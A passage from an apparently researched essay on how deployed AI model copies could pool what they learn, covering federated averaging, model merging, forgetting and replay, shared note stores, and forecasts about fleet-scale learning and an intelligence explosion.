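| Align, then average | 89.3% | 88.2% | 87.3% |

The choice of method hardly matters with three participants, but with fifty, alignment scores more than ten points higher than plain averaging. Compressing the average product performed worst with ten and fifty participants, even though it is meant to approximate the correct average. This result is consistent with the finding about disrupted factors.

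Other groups' results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the setting. *CF-LoRA* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the alignment method scored 89.25% with 12 participants, against 89.00% for plain averaging. Ma and colleagues report 79.73% for their own method against 76.69% for plain averaging when all adapters were the same size, and 79.57% against 67.20% when sizes differed. A developer that runs all the training itself can choose one adapter size, one starting point and short rounds, which would probably avoid most of this error without a special method.

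### Merging finished weights

Model merging does without the repeated rounds. Each fork completes its training, and the server combines the results once. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) sets out the usual recipe, which starts by subtracting the common base from each fork:

τ_k = θ_k − θ_base

The difference τ_k, called a task vector, is everything that fork k changed. The server scales the differences and adds them to the base:

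θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_k τ_k

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in a fork trained on invoices and 0.49 in a fork trained on payroll. The changes are +0.03 and −0.01. With both λs at ½, the merged weight is 0.51. The λs don't have to add up to 1, so the developer could add both changes in full and get 0.52. If the λs are the shares n_k / n, the base cancels out and the formula becomes federated averaging, so merging is the same as one very long federated round.

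Developers can also subtract differences. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) describes building a task vector by analogy. For example, a developer who wants a model for German contracts could take the vector for English contracts, add the one for German invoices and subtract the one for English invoices.

Each participant sends the server a finished set of weights or a finished adapter in one transfer instead of hundreds. The server combines them by arithmetic, without examples or training. The participant's records are not sent, but a copy's weights may contain parts of the records it has memorised, and the server can see each copy's weights separately unless it uses the cryptographic methods mentioned above. Accuracy is harder to predict than with the other methods because no later round corrects a bad merge.

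Merging depends on a shared starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 examples and averaged their weights. The averaged model did better on the full training data than either model alone when both had started from the same random weights, but much worse than either when they had started from different ones.

Averaging two separately trained models can fail because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Suppose unit 1 responds to credit notes and unit 2 to freight charges in one model, and these roles are swapped in the other. Both models work equally well, but averaging them gives two units that each respond weakly to both. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that forks of one pretrained model avoid this because pretraining has already given each unit its role, and fine-tuning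 largely preserves it.

They also give a bound on the damage from averaging two models:

L(θ_avg) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (β/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

L is the loss, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. If two forks move twice as far apart, the upper bound on how much averaging can raise the loss becomes four times as large. The actual increase may be far smaller, and averaging may even lower the loss, as it did with the digit recognisers. Forks of a deployed model start from the same checkpoint, so their units should match at first. The bound becomes weaker the longer they train separately.

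Merging can fail even when the models share a base. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged a mathematics model with a programming model. Each had solved over 80% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the merged model solved 22.0%. To predict such failures, the paper proposes a check that needs only the weights and a few minutes of computing.

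For each weight, the check takes the average of the forks' squared changes and subtracts the square of their average change. If two forks both moved a weight by +1, the result is 1 − 1 = 0, and averaging keeps the full change. If one moved it by +1 and the other by −1, the result is 1 − 0 = 1, and averaging cancels both changes. The warning score combines these values with the number of forks and the size of the merged change. Lee and colleagues fixed a danger threshold, then correctly predicted the outcome of 12 of 14 new merges. For merges above the threshold, they shrink the averaged changes and set the smallest to zero. This brought the mathematics score back to 81.4%.

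The check can also help decide how often to merge. When the researchers kept training two forks at a fixed learning rate, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, so forks that train four times as long before merging would have about twice the score.

### Grouping similar participants

All the methods described so far produce one set of weights for everybody. If participants want different things, the server can average each participant's weights only with those of similar participants. Yi and colleagues do this with adapters. They noticed that when participants' data differ, their B matrices move apart but their A matrices stay similar, so they use B to measure similarity.

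For the first four rounds, the server averages only the A matrices, and each participant keeps its own B. The server then compares the Bs and sorts the participants into two to four groups. For the remaining 46 rounds, A stays frozen, and the server averages the Bs within each group. Freezing A also removes the adapter error.

With 12 participants, grouping similar ones gave an average accuracy of 90.51%, against 89.00% for one adapter shared by all. Sorting participants into groups at random gave 87.99%, so the gain came from matching similar participants, not from having smaller groups. The difference was much larger, 93.94% against 78.37%, when the researchers made the participants' data extremely unequal. But in that test, a group's model could do well simply by favouring the group's usual answer. The tasks have only two or three possible answers, so some participants may have had examples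 of just one or two, and each participant's test data were skewed in the same way.

Grouping could preserve the importer's lesson about freight. If many firms use accounting software that puts freight in account 5120, a group of those firms could learn it without passing it on to anyone else. But the method fixes the number of groups in advance and sorts participants only once. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't adapt when new participants join or their data change, and both happen all the time in a deployed fleet. Grouping also replaces the single shared model with a separate version for each group.

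### Exchanging answers instead of weights

Participants can also share what they have learned as text. The simplest way is to keep a common store of written notes, which leaves the weights unchanged. Abourayya and colleagues instead use text to change the weights. Each participant first trains on its own records, then answers the same list of public questions. The server converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar answers. For each question, it selects the answer nearest the centre of the largest group. The participants then train on the selected answers and their own records, and the cycle repeats.

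Each participant shares only its answers to public questions. With 1,024 questions and 128-token answers, it sends about 0.26 megabytes per round, compared with 530 megabytes for the adapter on the 405-billion-weight model. Abourayya and colleagues report that sharing answers reduces the total data sent by a factor of 194 to 1,006, depending on the adapter, but they compare the text from ten participants with the adapter from one, so the reduction per participant is ten times larger. The participants can also use entirely different models, which no method of averaging weights allows. In tests by Abourayya and colleagues, accuracy matched or came close to that of strong methods that share adapters. An answer can still repeat something from a private record, so firms with sensitive data would need further protection.

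The method can pass on only what the public questions bring out. If no question deals with credit notes, the bookkeeper's correction stays with the importer. Choosing the largest group also works against new lessons. Suppose three of ten participants have learned to book credit notes correctly and the other seven still enter them as debts. The server would select a wrong answer and send it to all ten, and the three would then train on it alongside their own correct records. Averaging weights might have weakened what the three had learned, but it wouldn't have trained them on the wrong answer.

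Each participant also keeps its own weights, so this exchange alone doesn't produce a common model. To get one, the developer would have to train the shared weights on the selected answers and send the updated weights to every copy.

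## What is lost when many copies change the same weights?

A merge can be computed correctly and still lose most of what the copies learned. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *In-Cell Learning*. They had several separate training processes put different facts into the same model, then tested how many of the facts the merged model could recall.

### Several writers, one model

The experiment used a 1.7-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen3 that stores each weight in 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each value covers a range of numbers that round to it. If 0.50 covers everything between 0.45 and 0.55, a weight stored as 0.50 can be changed to 0.53 and will still round to 0.50. Liu and colleagues keep all changes inside these ranges, so anyone can recover the original file exactly by rounding.

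One experiment divided invented facts among two or four writers, trained a weight change for each writer, and combined the changes in several ways. One method let each writer use the whole gap and averaged the resulting changes. Another gave each of K writers 1/K of the gap and added the changes.

| Writers | Combination | Own facts recalled before merging | All facts recalled after merging | Perplexity |
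|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 55.8% | 56.1% | 39.4 |
| 2 | Average | 56.4% | 24.9% | 35.1 |
| 2 | Add | 40.3% | 20.3% | 80.1 |
| 4 | Average | 57.3% | 13.9% | 32.1 |
| 4 | Add | 29.2% | 4.9% | 548.9 |

The last column measures general language ability by perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage. Lower perplexity is better. The unmodified model scores 28.5, meaning it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28.5 equally likely words. At 548.9, the model has lost most of its ability to predict ordinary text. Averaging does less damage because it shrinks every change, but that also weakens the model's recall of the facts.

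Recall fell even when two writers could not overwrite each other's weights. Liu and colleagues gave each writer different matrices to change, and recall still dropped from 37.0% to 19.2%. The invented facts all follow one sentence template and differ only in the names. Each writer's change responded to the template, so it also altered the model's answers about the other writer's facts. The correct answer for a newly memorised fact often scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, so a small change can make the model answer wrongly.

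Writers with different subjects did much better. The researchers divided a collection of real facts into medicine and everything else, and penalised each writer for changing the model's predictions on unrelated text. Two such writers recalled 92.9% of their facts before the merge, and the merged model recalled 86.6%, with a perplexity of 29.6. The merged model kept 50.7% of the facts with four writers and 2.4% with eight. Of the four writers, the two with the least material had 24% and 3% of their facts kept, and the other two had 56% each. Without the penalty, recall with four writers fell from 94.8% before the merge to zero after it.

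What copies learn from doing different firms' accounts would probably resemble the invented facts more than the medical ones. One firm might book freight to account 5120 and another to a different account. Because their ledgers otherwise look alike, training on one firm's books would easily affect the entries for the other.

Repeated rounds of training and merging, as in federated averaging, recover part of what a single merge loses. If a merge damages a writer's facts, the writer's training loss on those facts is higher in the next round, and training repairs some of the damage. For the same total training, three rounds gave 33.1% recall of the invented facts with two writers, compared with 26.3% for a single merge. With four writers, recall was 28.0% after three rounds and 13.8% after a single merge.

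On the real facts, four writers reached 77.7% recall after six rounds, with a perplexity of 30.1. Eight writers reached only 27.2%, and at least one of them had no facts left in the merged model. Recall with eight writers rose by ten points in the last round, so more rounds would probably have helped.

### Twenty facts in a row

Even when only one copy updates the weights, later updates can damage what earlier ones taught, and in a pool every round changes weights that previous rounds have already changed. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. Afterwards they asked the model questions that weren't in the training data, such as whether a zorvathine vessel would stay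 solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

When training repeated each fact in the same two formats, the final model answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly.

Putting the fact in the prompt worked much better. With the fact in its prompt, the original model answered 91% of questions correctly under lenient grading, which accepts any answer containing the fact. A closer comparison uses strict grading and only questions that require applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge. The model trained on varied examples got about 46% of these right from its weights alone and 77% with the fact also in its prompt.

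The twenty facts also damaged other abilities. On a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions, the same model's average fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. (Safety training sits in the same weights, so it faces the same risk.)

Whether a fact survived depended mainly on how the researchers taught the facts that followed. In a separate test, the model learned one fact and then ten others. Accuracy on the first fact ended at 8% to 9% when the researchers taught the ten with repeated statements, and at 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. Teaching the credit-note lesson more thoroughly may therefore not protect it, because its survival depends on how the trainer writes all the later lessons from other firms. Repetition also moved the weights further, so part of the effect may come from the size of the updates.

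Many of the lost facts had left traces in the model. O'Neill and colleagues examined facts from the repeated-statement runs that the model could no longer answer any questions about. The sentences stating these facts kept a median of 69% of their original increase in log-probability. Most of the model's wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. The model seems to have lost access to the old facts more than the facts themselves, although nobody has shown that they can be recovered.

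### Why old lessons fade, and what helps

In ordinary training, the trainer computes each step from the new lesson's loss alone. For a small step, the effect on an old lesson's loss is approximately

ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

When the model learns a new lesson, the loss on an old one falls if the dot product of the two lessons' gradients is positive, meaning that the same weight changes help both. If the dot product is negative, learning the new lesson raises the old loss, and nothing in the update corrects for this.

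Replay mixes examples of old lessons into the new training. With equal weight on both, the effect becomes

ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new + ‖∇L_old‖²)

The added term always pushes the old loss down, and it grows as the old loss gets steeper. Liu and colleagues taught a model six sets of 500 facts in sequence. After the sixth, it retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set. Replaying a sample of the earlier material raised this to 84.8%. Of all 3,000 facts, the model recalled about 13% without replay, 31.0% with replay, and 61.2% when it trained on all the facts together.

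A developer that pools the records trains on all of them together within a round, but doing the same across rounds is harder. If a hundred rounds bring equal amounts of new data and each one replays everything before it, the developer processes 5,050 rounds' worth of data (1 + 2 + … + 100). Replaying only a sample of the old data requires less processing, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the material to rehearse keeps growing with experience. Replay also requires the developer to keep the importer's ledger, or something derived from it, long after the round that first used it.

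Replay doesn't preserve a model's ability to learn new material, either. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion weights learned six sets in sequence, with replay and periodic re-rounding. Recall of every earlier set ended above 92% of its initial level, but recall of a newly taught set fell from 76.1% for the first to 37.6% for the sixth. Rounding explains only part of this decline, because a version without the rounding restriction still learned the sixth set only 62% as well as the first. Both versions lost about 14 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense prediction.

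Lin and colleagues instead try to limit which weights change when a model learns something new. They replace one layer of a small model with a table of a million slots, and the model reads only a few of them for each token. Training then updates only the slots that the model reads often for the new material but seldom for ordinary text. After the model learned 1,000 new facts this way, its score on a separate set of general knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with an adapter and 89% when training changed all the weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such tables to already trained models and again found little forgetting.

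A pool could put lessons about accounts and chemistry into different slots, but two findings suggest that keeping lessons apart in the weights isn't always enough. Liu's two writers interfered even though they shared no weights. When O'Neill and colleagues pushed successive adapters to use more separate directions, accuracy on questions that require using earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

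In self-distillation, a student learns to match the probabilities of a teacher, which is the same model with a worked example in its context. This works much like the hints in *OpenClaw-RL*. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used it to teach one model several skills in sequence without making it worse at the earlier ones (*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise found less forgetting when the student trained on its own answers than when it trained on the teacher's.

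The results for facts are less encouraging. After training on O'Neill's twenty facts, models trained on the student's answers got 27% to 31% of questions right, compared with 13% for training on the teacher's answers and 46% for ordinary training on varied examples. The invented facts mostly contradict what the model learned earlier, so a method that starts from the model's own answers may suit them poorly. *iSDFT* (2026) adds that the standard version uses the teacher's probabilities as the complete target, which favours learning over retention.

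Google's approach adds weights to the model to store new lessons. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that alternates between waking periods, when it takes in new material, and sleep periods, when it takes in little or none. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method in October 2026. The model has blocks of weights that change at different speeds. Before a fast block changes, the trainer adds a small module to the next slower block and trains that module to reproduce what the model could do with the old fast block. The other weights stay frozen during this transfer. In the next stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has just learned, and reinforcement learning rewards it when that material improves its later answers.

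In one test, the model trained on 200 passages and then answered questions without seeing the passages. It got 46.2% right, compared with 31.9% before training and 32.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Without the practice material from dreaming, it got 36.2%, so most of the gain came from that material.

Another test trained the model on Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Both languages were absent from its original training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did badly on at least one of them. With three stages of consolidation, it translated both nearly as well as when it had learned each alone. A sleep phase could fit naturally between a pool's rounds, but these tests had only one learner, so they don't show what happens when the modules come from many writers.

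### One lesson among thousands

None of these remedies restores a lesson that averaging has already diluted. Suppose N forks train separately, and only one of them learns that a certain bank's export leaves out the last day of the month. Call the weight change for this lesson Δ. If the server gives every fork equal say and the others' changes have no bearing on the lesson, the common weights receive

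(Δ + 0 + … + 0) / N = Δ/N

Averaging a thousand forks reduces a lesson learned by only one of them to a thousandth of its strength. Its success rate need not fall in the same proportion, because the model's top answer changes only when the right answer's score passes the wrong one's. Suppose the model scores the wrong answer 2 points above the right one, and one fork's training raises the right answer by 5, which puts it 3 points ahead in that fork. If the effect shrinks in proportion, averaging with one other fork that didn't learn the lesson leaves a gain of 2.5, which is still enough. With two such forks the gain is 1.67, and the model's top answer is wrong again.

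More rounds can restore the lesson if the fork keeps its records and relearns it each time. In the ideal case, each round closes 1/N of the remaining gap, so after r rounds the common weights hold a share of

1 − (1 − 1/N)^r

Four forks get 82% of the way in six rounds, but a thousand forks need 693 rounds to get halfway. At Cursor's pace of one round every five hours, that would take about 144 days.

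If m of the N forks learn the same lesson and store it in the same way, it enters the average with weight m/N instead. Equal averaging therefore gives more weight to lessons that many copies share. This usefully weakens one copy's mistakes and the importer's freight rule, but it weakens a valuable discovery by a single copy just as much, so a pool has to select lessons as well as average them.

Liu and colleagues tried a crude form of selection that keeps, for each weight, only the largest change any writer made. With eight writers, it reached 81.3% recall after three rounds, compared with 27.2% after six rounds of averaging. But perplexity rose to 53.8 and at least one writer still lost all its facts, so the largest change to a weight is not reliably the one most worth keeping.

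Choosing among lessons is easier before training, while they are still separate records. One record in a thousand supplies only a thousandth of the average gradient, but as the model learns the common lessons, their gradients shrink and the rare record makes up a larger share of the total. The developer can also repeat that record or generate varied examples from it. Someone must first decide that it deserves the extra weight, though, and a correction that only one bookkeeper has made could be a discovery or an error.

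### Notes instead of weights

A shared store of written lessons avoids much of this loss, because adding a note needn't change the others. *MELD* (2026) compared a store merged from many agents' memories with a single central store. Merging didn't measurably reduce retrieval, since the merged store returned 63.0% of the facts needed for a question among its top five results and the central one returned 61.9%.

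The agents in *Learning on the Job* kept their weights frozen and wrote rules into such a store. They attempted each of 97 simulated banking requests four times and could search about 700 policy documents throughout. Without the store, the open model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts. With the store, it succeeded in 10.3% when it was told afterwards only whether it had succeeded, and in 17.0% when it was also shown the correct actions after a failure. With the same corrections, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7%.

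Notes don't preserve everything either. After Mistral Large solved a task using rules from corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The rules also helped little with unfamiliar tasks. Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks on its first attempts with corrections, compared with 6 without the store, even though the store already had some lessons from other tasks. The researchers, who work for the company that makes the memory system, suggest this is because the tasks have little in common. The feedback was also always correct, whereas bookkeepers' feedback will sometimes be wrong.

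These agents had to find the right note themselves, whereas O'Neill's model received the right fact in its prompt. Liu and colleagues compared retrieval with storing facts in the weights, using questions about obscure subjects. A model with the facts in its weights answered 82% to 90% of the questions correctly and used 75 tokens per question, while retrieval used 90 to 827. Retrieval was reliable when every fact had its own entry, but its accuracy fell to between 41% and 74% when the index held larger chunks of text. So weights have an advantage for knowledge that a copy needs all the time. However, that model had learned from a single writer, and a pool would first have to preserve the facts through the merge.

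### Principle or present method

Most of these losses look like faults of present methods. Pretraining already puts the work of millions of authors into one set of weights by training on all of it mixed together. On a smaller scale, Liu's model recalled almost five times as many of 3,000 facts when it learned them together as when it learned them in sequence without replay. Lack of capacity can't explain that difference, because the model was the same. O'Neill and colleagues raised accuracy on earlier facts from 1% to 46% by changing only the training examples, which also suggests that methods can still improve a lot.

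Some limits would remain under any training method. If only one of N copies learns a lesson, equal averaging divides its weight change by N. One set of weights also can't reliably give opposite answers to the same input. If two firms want freight recorded in different accounts and nothing in the context identifies the firm, the model will get one of them wrong. A shared store of notes would have the same problem unless someone labelled each note with the firm it applies to.

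The decline in the ability to learn is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues trace part of it to their training method, but the model without the gap restriction declined too. A pool would have to run for hundreds of rounds, but their longest sequence had twenty sets of facts. They also merged at most eight writers, and used a model far smaller than those that serve large fleets.

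## How much would a large fleet gain by learning together?

If developers can avoid the losses from merging, a large fleet could gather experience far faster than any person. Some forecasters expect this alone to make AI improve explosively. Others expect the gains to shrink as the fleet grows, or to be limited by how quickly real-world feedback arrives. Cursor's gains of a few percent aren't enough to decide between these views, because Composer learns little from each user beyond a score.

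### One learner in every job

Patel (2025) made the best-known forecast in a June essay. He argues that language models are less useful than they seem because they don't improve with practice the way an employee does. Once a model can learn on the job, its copies could work throughout the economy and combine what they learn, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thinks this AI might soon become a superintelligence without any further progress in algorithms, and he calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". It wouldn't require AI systems inside a laboratory to do the research that produces better AI systems, as the more familiar kind of intelligence explosion does.

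Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar learner to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said a developer might release a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little, and send it out to become a programmer or a doctor. When Patel asked whether this would lead to an explosion, Sutskever said that very rapid economic growth was possible but that its speed was hard to predict. He said the new worker would be very efficient, but the world is big and its parts move at different speeds.

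Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds a mechanism that the researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him. Specialised agents work and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which absorbs it in batches. Patel expects this ability to improve over years and rivals to copy each early success, so he doesn't expect the first company to dominate the market.

These are the main dates and odds:

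| Forecast | Who and when | Date or odds |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish, as well as a good manager could in a week | Patel, June 2025 | 50% by 2028 |
| AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Patel, June 2025 | 50% by 2032 |
| The same | Daniel Kokotajlo, in reply to Patel | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| AI learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result | Sutskever, November 2025 | 5 to 20 years |
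| Laboratories release something they call continual learning | Patel, December 2025 | Probably in 2026 |
| Continual learning reaches human level | Patel, December 2025 | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives an earlier date than Patel because he expects AI systems to speed up AI research first. The blogger Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, would also bet on earlier dates than Patel gave in both of his June forecasts. He thinks notes, adapters and occasional fine-tuning can already do part of what continual learning would do.

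The 2026 forecast is the only one that is nearly due, and so far it has come true only loosely. Composer's live training is limited to programming, and Google's sleep method is still at the research stage.

### Why identical copies can share so much

Geoffrey Hinton gives a more basic reason to expect large gains. A brain's knowledge depends on that brain's quirks, so nobody can copy it into another brain. People have to teach each other instead, and Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls education "a slow and painful process". Digital copies have the same weights, so a change made for one also fits the others. Thousands of them can study different data and then average their weight changes.

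In a later interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share. Speech carries perhaps a few dozen bits a second, so one person would need centuries to say that much.

Hinton's argument already describes ordinary training, in which many machines process different data and combine their results at every step. He says this is why GPT-4 and Gemini could learn thousands of times more than any one person. For a deployed fleet, though, a trillion bits is the most that one exchange can carry, and the copies may have much less to send. The text of a long session is only about 160,000 bits, so it would take more than six million such sessions to fill one exchange. A thousand copies with one session each would fill less than 0.02% of it. What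 a fleet can learn therefore depends more on what its copies experience and how well the training method uses it than on how fast they can share.

### What the millionth copy adds

Patel himself doubts that the gains keep growing with the fleet. In his December essay, he imagines copies of a model working as consultants. Each of the first 1,000 copies learns a lot, the next 1,000 learn less, and the millionth may never encounter anything important that the other 999,999 have not.

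A little probability shows why. Suppose each copy has a chance p of meeting a certain lesson on a given day. If the copies' jobs are independent, the chance that at least one of N copies meets it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Growing a fleet from 1,000 copies to 1,000,000 helps only with rare lessons. If one copy in a million encounters a lesson each day, such as an odd tax rule that applies to very few importers, a fleet of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of encountering it on a given day and would wait nearly three years on average. A fleet of 1,000,000 has a 63% chance and would usually encounter it within a day or two. But if one copy in a hundred encounters the lesson each day, 1,000 copies are already almost certain to find it that day, so the other 999,000 add almost nothing.

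The value of a very large fleet therefore depends on how many rare lessons there are and how much they matter. Patel guesses that the gains will follow a power law in the number of copies. Nobody has measured one, so take an invented example in which the share of the original errors that remains after learning is

N^(−1/3)

The first 1,000 copies remove 90% of the errors, and the next 999,000 remove only another 9%, leaving 1%.

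Those last nine points can still be worth a lot. Suppose a month's accounts take 50 entries and the model at first gets 20% of entries wrong, so it almost never produces a flawless month. Learning from 1,000 copies cuts its error rate to 2%, and 36% of months are flawless (0.98^50). Learning from a million copies cuts the error rate to 0.2%, and 90% are flawless. If the firm has to check everything until the books are reliably right, it may get more value from the later copies than from the first thousand. Patel notes in the same essay that white-collar work has "O-ring dynamics", meaning that one faulty part can spoil the whole product.

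The best measurement so far of how fleet size affects learning comes from the robots that learned to pack phones. Going from 16 robots to 96 cut the failure rate from 13.3% to 1.7%, a much steeper fall than the cube-root example would predict. However, this was a single task, and a hundred robots is well within the range where Patel also expects every copy to learn a lot.

The formula also assumes that a copy will recognise a lesson when it encounters one. A million identical copies may all make the same mistake and overlook the same clue. Patel asked Sutskever how much a laboratory would gain from many copies of him, and Sutskever expected diminishing returns because "you want people who think differently". A deployed fleet has some protection against these shared errors because its copies do different work and different people correct them. The fleet must also keep a rare lesson after a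 copy finds it, and plain averaging would dilute a lesson from one copy in a million almost to nothing.

Learning may also take a lot of computation. In a reply to Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expects training runs of 10²⁷. One such run would use as much computation as more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a model could learn from each experience as well as the best people do, with the same amount of computation, he thinks it would become vastly superhuman almost at once. He therefore expects AI either to need more experience than people or to use more computation on each piece of it. If it uses more computation, the gains from pooling might come much more slowly than Patel suggests.

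### Practice in the real world

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) places learning at work much later in the story. Forethought, a research organisation, divides future progress into three phases:

1. **Scaling.** Developers continue with roughly today's methods until AI systems match people at AI research.
2. **Software intelligence explosion.** AI systems rapidly improve AI methods inside a data centre.
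3. **Broad deployment.** AI learns thousands of specific jobs from data about each of them.

A shortage of data could slow any phase. Developers may have too few examples, examples that aren't good enough, or no examples of a particular skill. Forethought calls these problems of quantity, quality and coverage. Coverage is the main problem for broad deployment, because developers have no record of how people do most jobs.

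Forethought expects that AI researchers in the data centre will by then have found a way to learn from as little data as people need. If 1,000 people in one job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Knowledge specific to one person's position would take longer to learn, since AI would have to shadow that person. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. On this account, the rapid gains start with AI research in the data centre, and a fleet's shared experience is used later to complete the automation.

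Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI can't become good at most work without practising it in the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. His argument has four steps:

- AI systems get good at what they practise, and skill in one field transfers poorly to others.
- For most work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, step by step. Programming is an exception, since the code is the work.
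- Better learning algorithms can't make up for data that don't exist.
- Simulations can't supply the data either. A laboratory can't tell whether a simulated negotiation is realistic without access to real ones, and what customers want becomes known only when somebody offers them something.

Reed cites SWE-bench, a benchmark for software repair by models, as a warning about tests. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept.

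The two accounts disagree most about whether a laboratory could invent a very good learning method on its own. Forethought argues that it could, because learning methods can transfer widely. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning method behind AlphaZero mastered both games. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Reed replies that evolution selected on a varied set of real problems, which an isolated data centre lacks. Forethought's examples support its claim about transfer, and its plan includes testing learning methods on some real tasks. But a good method still needs data to learn from, and Forethought plans to collect it by putting cameras in workplaces. Both accounts therefore need data from real work, and they differ mainly over how long it would take to gather.

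Adding copies can't shorten some of that time. A million copies working for one day collect about 2,700 years of experience, but none of it shows whether a tax return filed that morning will survive an audit two years later. Pooling speeds up learning most where the result of an action is known quickly, as with Cursor's edits. For slower work, a large fleet can collect many results at once, but no sooner than a single copy would get its first.

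### Would ordinary retraining do the same?

Developers might get most of these gains without continual learning. A developer could collect a week of experience from each of a million copies and use it a month later to train the next model. Knowledge would then build up from model to model, much as it does when people teach the next generation.

One reply is that a model can't improve just by studying its own output. Let p(x) be the probability that the model with its present weights produces the text x. If it trains on a very large sample of its own texts, the average push on the weights is

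Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1, so the training updates cancel out and the model doesn't change. If the developer mostly samples the most likely words, repeated training makes the model more certain of them, whether or not they are right. A copy that records credit notes as debts would produce thousands of examples of that mistake for its successor to learn from.

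This reply works only against training on unselected output. If the developer multiplies each term by a score, the sum becomes the policy gradient that Cursor uses and is generally no longer zero. Everything the model learns then comes from the score, which the developer can base on a bookkeeper's correction, a passing test or the result of an experiment. A new model can also learn from checked work. Pooled continual learning needs the same checks, since frequent training on unchecked work would only repeat the mistakes sooner.

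The remaining difference is speed. A month contains about 146 five-hour rounds. Monthly retraining only delays lessons that are independent of each other, but some lessons can be learned only after others. For example, a copy may have to get credit notes right before anyone notices that it also misreads the exchange rate on them. A chain of such lessons advances by about one step a month with monthly retraining, but can advance as fast as feedback arrives with short rounds. We don't know how much of the economy's work has this structure, and the case for a rapid explosion depends heavily on it.

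### Why companies would want to pool

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel expects competition to push laboratories towards learning from deployment. The company with the best model attracts more demanding work, gets more feedback from it, and improves its model further. This seems to conflict with his view in December that earlier advantages of this kind had done little to reduce competition, but both can be true if the returns diminish. In the cube-root example, a company with ten times as many copies as its rival would have a little under half as many errors, a clear but not unbeatable lead.

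Sutskever expects companies to specialise instead. One might put a great deal of work into becoming excellent at litigation, and others would rather learn something else than repeat that work. Patel objected that whichever company had such a learner first could put a copy in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his strong intuition was that this wouldn't happen.

Patel also expects laboratories to release their best models earlier. By his account, Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 but didn't release it publicly until June. If models learned mainly from deployment, a company that waited four months would miss about 580 rounds at Cursor's pace, while a rival with a weaker model learned from its customers.

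Customers would also find it harder to switch suppliers. Today a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. Patel compares leaving a model that has learned a firm's ways to firing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement. The supplier could then charge more. This lock-in comes mostly from what the model has learned about one firm, so a private fork would create it even without pooling. Pooled lessons improve the model for every customer, including new customers.

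Patel predicts that, to get the data, laboratories may subsidise customers who let them train on their sessions, and may refuse their best models to firms that won't. OpenAI had already been offering such a subsidy for about 20 months when he wrote. According to its *Good News! Extended*, it began giving free daily tokens in December 2024 to organisations that shared their inputs and outputs. OpenAI now offers eligible organisations up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, according to *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. It also discounts the use of models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning for customers who share the training data.

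Anthropic offered a similar discount until the end of July 2025. Its *About the Development Partner Program* still invites organisations to share their Claude Code sessions for training but no longer mentions a discount. Both companies say they don't train on business customers' data by default, and neither programme reserves the best models for customers who share data.

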